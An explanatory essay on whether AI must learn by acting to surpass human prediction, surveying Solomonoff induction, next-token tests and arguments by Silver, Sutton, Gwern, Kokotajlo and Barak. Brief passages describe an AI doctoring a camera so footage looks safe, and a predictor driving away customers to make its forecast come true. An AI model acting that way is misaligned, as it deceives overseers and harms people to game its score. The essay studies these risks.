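# Does an AI have to learn by acting in order to predict better than humans?

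## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Most AI systems learn about the world from records that people have made. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A child also learns by listening and watching, but she turns her head, takes toys apart and asks questions too, and what she does affects what she learns next. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. The question is whether a system that only reads and watches could learn to predict the world better than people do, or whether it must also act.

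The question can be framed as a comparison between two AI systems, a reader and an experimenter. The reader has every book, journal, film and instrument log up to last year, and can't get any more. The experimenter starts with the same library but can also order measurements and run trials. Both have to predict things like whether a compound will lower blood pressure, whether a bridge will hold, and whether a government will fall before June. The experimenter should do at least as well as the reader if it uses its options sensibly. The dispute is over how much better it would do, and whether there are questions on which the reader could never match it, however large its library.

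*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares two positions. The first is that training on prediction, with enough data and computing power, has already produced broad competence, and that the same method, with further training and tools, may lead to general intelligence. The second is that biological brains are the better guide, and that in brains thinking is never separate from action and exploration.

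A system's *epistemic vantage point* is what it is in a position to know and predict. The vantage point is superior when the system knows or predicts more than the people overseeing it. *Passive learning* is learning from data that the learner had no part in choosing or producing. In *agentic learning*, the system's own choices determine what it observes, tries or thinks about next, and those choices are selected for their results. The definition covers a camera that learns to swivel towards whatever improves its predictions, but not one that swivels at random, because random movements affect what it films without being selected for their results.

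A learner can be passive even when its data describe other people's actions, as a chemistry textbook describes many experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook alone and then carry out successful new experiments. The question here is therefore whether the learner itself has to act, even if other people's actions produced its data.

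### How to score a prediction

A forecast here is a probability, and a scoring rule turns that probability and the outcome into a number. The rule that matters most for AI is *log loss*, which is −log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Lower is better. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.8. If it rains, her loss is −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits. If it stays dry, her loss is −log₂ 0.2, about 2.32 bits. A forecaster who says 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit either way.

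Under log loss, a forecaster who exaggerates her confidence gets a worse score on average. If it rains on eight out of ten days like this one, a forecast of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. A forecast of 0.95 loses only 0.07 bits on the wet days but 4.32 on the dry ones, for an average of 0.92. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting what she really believes. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which in its simplest form squares the gap between forecast and outcome (0.04 for a forecast of 0.8 on a wet day). Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*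 (2025).

Nobody with the same evidence can average below 0.72 bits, and a forecaster who says 0.5 averages 0.28 bits more. She can remove the extra 0.28 bits by making better use of the evidence she already has. She can also look for new evidence, such as the pressure chart, which can lower the 0.72-bit minimum itself. Acting might help with either, so it is useful to distinguish them.

Developers also use log loss to train language models and other current foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses), as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. A model's total log loss over a text is almost exactly the length, in bits, of the file that an ideal compressor built on the model would produce, so a model that predicts the text better can compress it into a smaller file.

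Still, whether an AI predicts better than humans depends on which questions it is asked. Training loss is an average over the text, so common sentences dominate it. A model with a very low average loss may still do badly on a rare question, such as what would happen to the fish in a certain river if somebody dammed it tomorrow. Much of the argument over whether an AI has to learn by acting concerns questions like this one.

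### World models and ways of training them

To answer that question, a system needs an internal stand-in for the river. A *world model* is whatever inside a system lets it predict what will happen, including what would follow from an action. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before settling on one (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version, s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a). Given the present state of the world s and an action a, the model yields probabilities for the next state s′. The formula doesn't require the system ever to have performed a. In Quanta's example, people know without trying it that they shouldn't step in front of a moving train.

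Researchers disagree about how much of a world model current language models have. Quanta Magazine describes one that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets at random. If it had contained a consistent street map, it could have found detours. By the broad definition above, the system did have a world model, but a patchy one that worked well for the questions it had encountered and poorly once streets were blocked.

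Three training methods come up often. *Self-supervised learning* trains a model to predict hidden or later parts of its data from the rest. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe it as drawing an example from a given pool of data, splitting it into an input and a target, and adjusting the model to reduce its average error on the target. Next-word prediction is the best-known case. *Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce the recorded behaviour of others. The input is the situation somebody faced, and the target is what they did. *Reinforcement learning* makes choices more likely when higher reward followed them. The learner, or agent, observes a state, picks an action by a rule called its policy, and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting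 for less.

Passive and agentic learning differ mathematically in whether the learner's behaviour affects its training data. In ordinary self-supervised learning, the average is taken over a fixed pool of data. In reinforcement learning, it is taken over the situations that the policy itself brings about, so a change in behaviour changes the data. But either method can be passive or agentic. Reinforcement learning is passive when a developer runs it on old logs, and a robot can use self-supervision agentically by pointing its camera where its predictions are worst and training on the footage. Chatbots are trained with both methods. They go through a long phase of next-word prediction, then a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of their answers.

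Infants learn both by observing and by acting. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Dupoux and colleagues attribute this to the statistics of what infants see. Babies learn to walk by trying, as they roll, crawl and topple over. Watching adults does not necessarily help, since at first babies don't try to copy how adults move. According to Dupoux and colleagues, learning by observation scales well with data but provides no way to decide what to look at next. They say learning by action can find new solutions, but it takes very many attempts and a reward that somebody has to specify well.

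### What counts as acting

"Acting" here includes things a system could do without moving anything outside a computer. Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, expects a future general AI to have some actions available, such as summoning a particular book and opening it to a particular passage. He doubts that a whole body matters much, and mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had lifelong quadriplegia. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists even smaller actions, such as choosing how long to learn, when to draw on an outside database and how best to acquire new data.

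Defining acting broadly enough to include choosing what to read makes it easier to accept that an AI must act, since few would deny that a good student chooses her books. But it also weakens what follows from the claim, because a learner's need to choose its own reading is no reason to put it in a robot or give it goals for the world beyond its reading.

An AI can act during training, at test time, or both. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert who first intervened on each variable in a small artificial system and then used the results to reach a goal. At test time the agents ran their own experiments, and they found and used causal links that had never occurred in the recordings. They had learned how to experiment from the recordings alone, but they still had to run experiments to find out how the new system worked.

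### Four claims that sound alike

People who say an AI must act can mean several things by "must". Suppose a system has to predict how much a new fertiliser will raise the wheat yield of a given field. It has farmers' records and may also have its own trial plots. Four claims are possible, each stronger than the one before.

- Acting helps. With the plots, the system predicts better than with the records it has. One fair comparison would establish this, and it is the least controversial of the four.
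- Acting is cheaper. Records from ten thousand farms would bring the system to a certain accuracy, and a dozen well-chosen plots would do the same.
- Acting is needed in practice. Enough records would settle the matter, but nobody has that many or is going to collect them, or the computing would cost more than anyone can pay.
- Acting is needed in principle. No quantity of records would do. Perhaps every farmer who bought the fertiliser also had good soil, and every farmer who went without had poor soil. A world in which the fertiliser works and a world in which only the soil matters could then produce exactly the same records.

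As in the last case, no amount of records can decide between two accounts of the world if both give every possible record of that kind the same probability. The claim about principle therefore depends on which records the learner has. If an agricultural college once spread the fertiliser on plots picked at random and published the yields, a system can tell the two worlds apart by reading the results. The example proves that somebody must have experimented, but it doesn't prove that this learner must.

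The comparison with people also makes the standard easier to meet. A passive system that can never answer the fertiliser question may still have a superior vantage point, because its overseers may be unable to answer it either, or because it predicts most other things better than they do. So showing that passive learning has limits doesn't show that it stops below the human level.

The literature often leaves unclear whether an AI must learn by acting or only benefits from it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, describes agency in AI systems as "a core element of how they can become more intelligent", and points to strategic games, vehicle control and programming. Success in those fields is good evidence that acting helps, but it does not by itself show that a passive learner could not have done as well, even with more resources.

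Which of the claims is true matters for AI safety. Once a system has a superior vantage point, its overseers can no longer check its work just by looking, and one plan is to ask it questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Part of it predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and a search then picks the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. Footage of a safe diamond can come from a safe diamond or from a doctored camera, and a good enough predictor must have information about which it is. The problem is getting the AI to report that information honestly. This should be simpler with a *non-agentic predictor*, a system that answers questions with probabilities and does not select its outputs for their effects on the world, because it would have no reason to slant its answers towards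 a preferred outcome. It would still not be trivial, because a model trained on people's answers could learn to give the answer a person would give, right or wrong, even without a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building such a predictor. If only a system that pursues goals can gain superior knowledge, overseers could not get that knowledge from a non-agentic predictor and would have to question a system with goals.

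### Five ways in which acting could help

"Acting" also bundles together several mechanisms, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

1. Choosing data. A learner that picks what to read or look at can skip what it already predicts well and spend its effort where it is unsure. In *active learning*, the learner picks which examples people should label for it, or which questions to ask.

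2. Intervening. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and watches what follows, whereas an observer takes the value that happens to occur. Spreading fertiliser on plots drawn by lot breaks its link with good soil. The trials could follow a timetable laid down in advance, so intervention does not always require an agent.

3. Following curiosity. A *curiosity reward* is a reward for meeting something new, surprising or informative, whatever its use for a task. Designers can compute it from the learner's own prediction errors, and it can keep a learner exploring where no other reward is in sight.

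4. Choosing computations. Having the facts is not the same as having worked out what follows from them. All the information about a chess position is on the board, yet no player can examine every continuation, and strong players look at the right ones. Choosing what to think about adds no observations. In terms of log loss, it cuts what a forecaster pays above the floor and leaves the floor where it was.

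5. Learning from one's own experience. A trained model can use information in its current input without any change to its weights, the numbers that training has set. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and by itself it leaves no trace in the model once the input is gone. *Continual learning* is lasting change to a system's knowledge and skill as its experience accumulates. A scientist who spends ten years on one problem does not start each morning from her university education. Whether an AI needs anything comparable to discover what nobody has yet written down, or could manage with a long enough input and good notes, remains in dispute.

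## Why some researchers think learning by acting is unavoidable

Researchers who think learning by acting is unavoidable argue from different starting points, including how the brain learns, the limited supply of human data, the many choices that go into any learning process, and the kinds of system that strong selection tends to produce. Some are writing about how a system could come to know more than people do, and others about how it could get more done. A good argument for one isn't always a good argument for the other.

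### A learner that starts from scratch

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of hypothetical AI that would learn the way a human brain does. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, and at first produces nothing useful. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, and among other things, it sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests that the human and squirrel cortex may run vaguely similar learning algorithms. They learn different skills largely because the human brainstem rewards things like high status, while the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

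Byrnes uses this picture to argue that future general AI will need an innate curiosity drive. A brain-like AI starts out knowing nothing about the world or itself, so it hasn't yet learned that finding things out is useful. Without a built-in push to explore, it won't gather the experience it needs. However, he puts a question mark beside this drive in his table of ingredients.

He thinks the drive is needed early in training and that developers can probably switch it off later. In his example, an AI that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprises even without the drive, because it has learned that doing so helps with inventing things. He also doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. A purely curious system might spend forever studying the patterns that a simple mathematical rule produces, or the shapes of clouds, and ignore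 people and technology. Human newborns seem to have a mechanism that forces their attention onto faces and speech, and he expects an AI to need something similar.

The solar-cell inventor would still run tests and seek information if its curiosity drive were switched off, though its motive would change. So Byrnes's concession about curiosity doesn't settle whether the system could work without acting.

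The assumption that the learner starts blank is the weaker point in Byrnes's argument when it is applied to AI in general. A language model doesn't have to find its own data. Writers and developers have already filled its training text with people, language and technology, which are the things Byrnes thinks a brainstem has to steer a newborn towards. If a capable system explores because it knows that exploring is useful, it might also get that knowledge from reading. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained did something like this on a small scale when they learned to experiment from recordings alone. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for a system that begins with nothing and has to collect all its data itself.

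In 2019, Byrnes considered it a real possibility, though far from certain, that self-supervised learning alone would lead to general AI. He imagined a system filling in a blank in a journal article, where the missing words describe how a treated cell looked under the microscope. Understanding biology better would help the system fill the blank, even after it understood biology better than any human. He wrote that getting beyond human knowledge this way requires training that pushes the system towards a better understanding than people have, a system capable of reaching it, and some way for users to get the knowledge out. Users may not get that knowledge just by asking, because a model trained on medical textbooks and asked how to cure Alzheimer's disease may reply as a textbook would, even if it could work out something better. Byrnes later added a note that the approach no longer excited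 him.

By early 2026 he was stressing a different side of language models. He told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that they draw their power mainly from imitation. During training they see tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. When they later meet a situation like one in that data, they do the useful thing that people did next. Human brains, he thinks, draw their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. He admitted that, had he been forced to guess beforehand, he would have been surprised by how much language models can now do. But he expects them to struggle more the further a task lies from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies have commissioned. (He has a separate argument about lasting changes to what a system knows.)

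The two positions are compatible. In 2019 Byrnes described what the training task rewards, and in 2026 he described what he thinks today's models actually learn from it. The task keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* illustrates this with a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The list's writer could easily pick two primes and multiply them, whereas a system that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. No model is going to manage that for very large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Only experiments can settle how far beyond human ability this training actually takes a model.

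### When human data run out

David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes the best-known recent case for learning by acting. Sutton is a Turing Award winner, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Their main argument has four premises.

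1. Imitating people gives a system many human abilities at a competent level, but developers have used up most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people understand, so existing human data can't capture them.
3. Any fixed procedure for generating artificial data falls behind as the system improves.
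4. An agent's own experience improves as the agent does.

Silver and Sutton conclude that superhuman ability in many important areas will have to come mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent produces by interacting with its environment. They write that imitation alone "likely cannot" produce it. Both men have since acted on this idea and now have a commercial stake in being right. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as *Era of Experience* (2026) reports, and Sutton and Khurram Javed talk about founding Oak Lab in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

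The first premise is about data from humans, but a system can also learn passively from the huge amounts of new data that weather satellites, gene sequencers and telescopes keep producing. These data are neither human data nor experience, the two categories that Silver and Sutton contrast. So even if the text runs out, it doesn't follow that a system has to act. Silver and Sutton also write that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", but they don't cite a measurement.

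The second premise is true if data "captures" an answer only when somebody has written that answer down. But existing data can be enough to work out an answer that nobody has written down yet. Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse mainly from positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded, and he needed years of calculation more than new observations. A new theorem is an even clearer case, since it follows from axioms that are already in textbooks. With a new drug, however, existing records may not be enough to determine whether it damages the liver, and then somebody has to try it.

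Silver and Sutton's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by trying out proofs in a program that checks whether each step follows from the rules. The checker's verdicts follow from the rules of logic, so AlphaProof learned which lines of reasoning work but never observed anything new about the outside world. It is good evidence that a system can go beyond the examples it started with by choosing its computations, but much weaker evidence about whether a system has to make its own observations.

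A proof checker also gives fast feedback that is never wrong, which is rare in the rest of the world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this when they discuss risks. Developing a drug still requires trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

Silver and Sutton also argue for *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an action. The people whose judgements serve as the reward for chatbots usually don't see what would happen if somebody followed an answer. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who only reads the recipe.

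This is a reasonable criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it is less of a problem for prediction. A model trained on ten thousand recorded recipes and the ratings of the people who ate the results is also scored against the eaters' judgments, so no expert's taste limits it. Log loss on measured outcomes is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, even when the learner didn't help produce those outcomes.

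Silver and Sutton argue that an AI without contact with reality will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They imagine an AI trained on human reasoning from different periods. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have reasoned in theistic terms, and with data from 300 years ago in Newtonian ones. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

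The history shows that somebody had to test the old ideas, but later learners could read the results, as with the fertiliser trials. The thought experiment works best for mistakes that people are making now and that no existing record exposes, because reading alone can't correct them. Nobody knows what share of the important open questions are like this, rather than ones somebody could answer from existing records with enough thought.

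According to Yining Hong's *Discovery Without and With a Self*, Sutton also argues that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that supervised learning supplies only the first. Hong replies that she has built a system that does all three with a language model. It samples many candidate plans, and the environment shows whether the chosen action succeeded. Her system shows that language models can take part in discovery, but it gets its evaluation by acting, so it doesn't show that a passive learner could do the same. A program can do the evaluation in mathematics, but in chemistry it may require a laboratory.

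### An agent can always choose not to act

Gwern Branwen makes a more general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He compares *tool AIs*, which only answer questions and leave people to decide what to do with the answers, with *agent AIs*, which take actions themselves. Part of his case is that firms will want to remove human overseers because they slow systems down. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, improving the software can't make the whole system more than twice as fast. This gives firms an economic reason to use agents, but it doesn't make the agents better informed.

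The other part concerns intelligence. Gwern thinks almost every stage of learning involves decisions that a system could learn to make better:

- Within a single computation, a network can decide which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
- During training, it can pick the examples to learn from next and how much to adjust itself after each mistake.
- When it collects data, it can ask for what it lacks. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat should ask for cats.
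- In its own design, it can search for better settings and network structures.
- Outside the computer, it can run experiments and change them as the results come in.

He uses "action" very broadly. The first item includes attention, the mechanism that lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Nearly all current language models use attention, and they learn it by predicting the next word in text that somebody else collected. If attention counts as acting, then language models already act, and the claim that an AI must act is no objection to them.

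Choosing its own data lets a system skip what it already predicts well, and Gwern gives two more reasons why it should help so much. First, experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained on their behaviour never sees what happens after one. Second, some successes are too rare to find by chance. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, but a robot that keeps improving on its best attempt will eventually manage one.

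One of his examples supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He says that a program would learn Go much less well from randomly generated positions than from positions in human games. This is surely right, but both are fixed datasets, and the second is better because skilled people chose the moves. The example shows that selecting data well matters a great deal, but a person can do the selecting. His stronger example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and then played against itself. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman level, through positions that never occurred in the human games.

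He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can't be worse. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, and then it is a tool. So every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to the tool and A the larger set open to the agent, then

best score in A ≥ best score in T,

because the best option on a list can't get worse when somebody adds more options to the list.

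The sign in the middle means "at least as good as", so the two scores may be equal. Gwern himself says someone could accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent. Whether the scores differ depends on what acting reveals. In the rain example, the minimum average loss was 0.72 bits. Suppose the pressure chart reads low on three days in four, and that it rains on 95% of those days and 35% of the others. Looking at the chart then lowers the minimum to about 0.45 bits. But if it rains on 80% of days whatever the chart reads, looking at it leaves the minimum at 0.72 bits.

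The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may produce neither. Suppose an agent and a tool each have 1,000 hours to learn to forecast crop yields. The tool spends all of them reading, while the agent spends 100 finding out that its trial plots are useless and the other 900 reading, so the agent ends up slightly behind. Gwern allows for this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring where it does. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and may need more data and much more computing power to train. But he claims that they do better in the long run, and that the gap probably grows as computers and datasets get bigger.

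The proof tells us about knowledge only if we also assume that the forecasting score excludes successes the system brought about itself. A system that can act may raise its score by making the world easier to forecast. If it predicts that a shop will close and then drives the customers away, it scores well even if it understands little about shops. Gwern mentions this danger, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised about AIs that answer questions.

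### Selecting for power and generality

Gwern compares systems that already exist side by side. Daniel Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, asks which kind of system turns up when developers search for the most capable one. He thinks of an agent as a feedback loop between a learner and a planner. The planner chooses actions that bring in more useful data and other resources, the learner improves, and the better-informed planner then does it again. His argument goes roughly like this:

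1. For a wide range of difficult goals, the best strategy is to gather knowledge and resources, use them to gather more, and turn to the goal itself later.
2. Systems that plan do this faster than systems that only learn from feedback or imitate others, especially where there is nobody good to imitate.
3. Selecting hard enough for systems that learn quickly and score highly in many different environments will find the best strategies.

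Kokotajlo argues that selecting for power and generality produces agents. He allows that powerful non-agents may be possible, but thinks developers would have to do "something clever and costly" to get one, such as selecting against agency. He compares agents to motor vehicles, which beat chains of conveyor belts for most transport jobs, though engineers could imagine a world where belts were cheaper. He regards his argument about agents as a similar empirical claim about our world. He describes the theory as a beta version at best, with no proof or decisive study behind it.

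Kokotajlo's conclusion is plausible if developers score a system on how well it does in many environments where its actions have consequences, because gathering resources then helps it score well. If they instead score it on predicting a fixed body of text, money, influence and fresh measurements can't improve its score, because the text already exists. Planning could still help it decide what to compute, but the first premise, that gathering resources is the best way to score well, no longer holds in general.

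In a discussion below Boaz Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Kokotajlo agreed that training a network to predict things mostly gives it intelligence without agency. But he added that with unlimited training of this sort, agency would appear anyway, particularly if the system had to predict the actions of earlier versions of itself. His second point was that a good predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and competition gives people a reason to do so. That second point is about what people will do with a predictor once they have one, so the predictor could still have learned everything it knows passively.

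His argument is also about achieving goals, and a system can be better at that without knowing more. He imagines that the first slightly superhuman agent needs 100 times as much experience as a person to learn anything, but runs as 100,000 copies that share what they learn. It overtakes people because the copies gather so much experience. He leaves open whether a system that only reads could do the same with a similar amount of recorded experience.

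### Barak's reply

Barak, a computer scientist, suggests in a 2023 essay that intelligence can be separated from agency. He compares intelligence to strength. A champion strongwoman can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres, which Barak can't do, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is, and the forklift has no goals of its own. He thinks a model trained to continue text can similarly supply intelligence to the person or AI using it. Almost any problem can be written as a text to continue. For example, one could give a model every physics paper from the past year and ask it to predict the next one.

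In his reply to Gwern in the comments, he accepts that developers can build agents and that agents are useful, but he disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. He thinks intelligence increases with the amount of computation used to build a model, and that fixed data allow far more computation because the model doesn't have to act and wait for a reward. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, went into next-word prediction, and the rest went into a light "adapter" that turned the predictor into a chatbot.

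Waiting for the result of each action can make learning much slower. Barak mentions 3.6 trillion training steps, by which he probably means individual predictions, because developers average many predictions into each adjustment of the model. If a system had to wait one second for the result of each action, collecting 3.6 trillion results would take about 114,000 years. A million copies working in parallel could collect them in six weeks, which is practical in a simulator but not in a hospital. Fixed data therefore has the largest advantage where actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. Its advantage is much smaller in Go and formal mathematics, where a computer can check results almost immediately.

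Gwern agrees with much of Barak's view. He writes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it mainly for learning to control things. AlphaGo fits both accounts, since it learned first from human games and then from its own play. Gwern and Barak differ mostly in how they treat limits on computation. Gwern claims that agents eventually do better, and Barak claims that most of the gain from a given amount of computation comes from prediction, so both could be right.

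Barak's argument also has a gap, because the share of computation that a stage of training uses isn't the same as its share of the result. A chemist's discovery may depend on her one year in a laboratory even if she spent twenty in classrooms. The 99.9% figure also describes a system from the early 2020s. Silver and Sutton point to later models, such as DeepSeek's, that developed problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning, and the proportions may be quite different for these. More computation also wouldn't help decide between two explanations that fit the records equally well, as in the fertiliser example.

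Kokotajlo told Barak that he was "preaching to the choir" on the narrow question of where today's models get their intelligence. Byrnes, who attributes most of the power of language models to imitation, would presumably agree. So Barak and the people who think an AI has to act largely accept that prediction on fixed data produced most of what current language models can do, but they disagree about what it takes to go further.

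### Premises that need evidence

None of these arguments establishes by logic alone that an AI must learn by acting. Each rests on at least one factual premise that experiments could support or undermine:

- Training on human data stops near the human level. A model trained only on fixed data that predicted the results of new experiments better than specialists do would count heavily against this.
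- Existing records, including those from instruments, leave many important questions open that a system's own observations would settle. This probably varies a lot between fields, and mathematics and medicine may be at opposite ends.
- A system that chooses its own data or computations predicts better for the same total cost. A fair test has to charge the agent for its exploration, including the attempts that led nowhere.
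- Successes in games and formal proof carry over to areas where feedback is slow, noisy or expensive.
- A curiosity drive is necessary even for a system that begins with a large body of text. The evidence Byrnes mentions comes from human development and from agents learning to play video games, and neither involves a learner that has already read most of what people have written.

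## How far prediction from fixed data goes

To show that an AI has to learn by acting, someone would have to identify something that passive learning can't do, or can't do with practical resources. Theorists have worked out what an ideal passive learner could predict, and engineers have built real ones and tested them. The ideal case helps separate the limits of passive learning from the limits of current software.

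### An ideal predictor that only watches

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of bits from the part already seen. *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and shorter programs count for more. A program that is l bits long gets a weight of 2^(−l), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The predictor's probability for a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. *The New AI* gives the formula as

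M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x.

Suppose only two programs still fit the data, a 12-bit program that outputs a 0 next and a 15-bit program that outputs a 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence, but each of the long ones has very little weight.

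The preference for short programs comes with a guarantee. Suppose the sequence comes from a source whose probabilities a k-bit program can compute. That program contributes to the sum, so the predictor gives every sequence at least about 2^(−k) times its true probability, μ(x):

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) μ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this into bits of log loss:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k.

So the predictor's total loss is at most about k bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start, even if the sequence is a trillion bits long.

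Solomonoff also proved a bound on squared error, where the error at each step is the gap between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most half of −ln P(μ), in the notation of *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015). *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) puts −ln P(μ) at roughly k ln 2, where k is the number of bits needed to describe the source, so the sum is at most about 0.35k. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347. Each step where the predictor is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 35,000.

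The bound requires only that the source be computable, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a very weak assumption. So in principle, a system that only watches a computable sequence can learn to predict what comes next almost as well as anyone could from the same sequence.

But the guarantee has three limits. First, it compares the predictor only with a forecaster who has the same records. If those records leave out the pressure chart, Solomonoff's predictor can't get below the minimum loss of 0.72 bits in the rain example. Second, the guarantee covers only continuations of the sequence itself. If farmers with good soil keep buying the fertiliser and the others keep doing without, the predictor will forecast all their yields very well, but its forecasts won't show whether the fertiliser works. Third, k may be enormous for a source as complicated as the world,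 in which case the predictor could make many mistakes before the bound began to help.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that nobody can run Solomonoff's full method, because the predictor would have to run every possible program and some programs never halt. A search procedure due to Leonid Levin can approximate the method by trying short, fast programs first, but its running time roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program it is looking for. Solomonoff's result therefore doesn't establish how well a passive learner can predict with the data and computers that people actually have.

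### People against language models

Language models are passive predictors that are practical to run. They are trained to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, and researchers have tested them against humans at this task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in random passages from a collection of web pages, showing them the right answer after each guess.

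The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

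Part of this gap may arise because the models' text is split in a way that is unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They weren't sure why, because this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Training scores models on the probabilities they give, so picking the likeliest token isn't quite what they learn to do. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers estimated people's log loss indirectly. They showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by the language model GPT-2 small. The participants chose one of eleven percentages for how likely the first candidate was to be the real one. Over 1,640 such comparisons, people's estimated log loss was worse than GPT-2 small's. This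 is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and people are often bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

By 2022, passively trained systems that now look primitive already predicted the next token in ordinary web text better than humans. This advantage is narrow. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have it because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that they may still be poor at planning. A model that knows how often thousands of surnames follow "Senator" will often predict the next token better than a person without understanding politics any better.

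### What a text can require of its predictor

People write better prose than GPT-2 but predict prose less accurately. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer only has to find one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, develops this distinction in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which is also the source of the prime number example.

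He also gives the example of human mistakes. A person needs no skill to make an error, but predicting exactly which error she will make requires knowing her very well. Similarly, an author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a limited number of computing steps for each.

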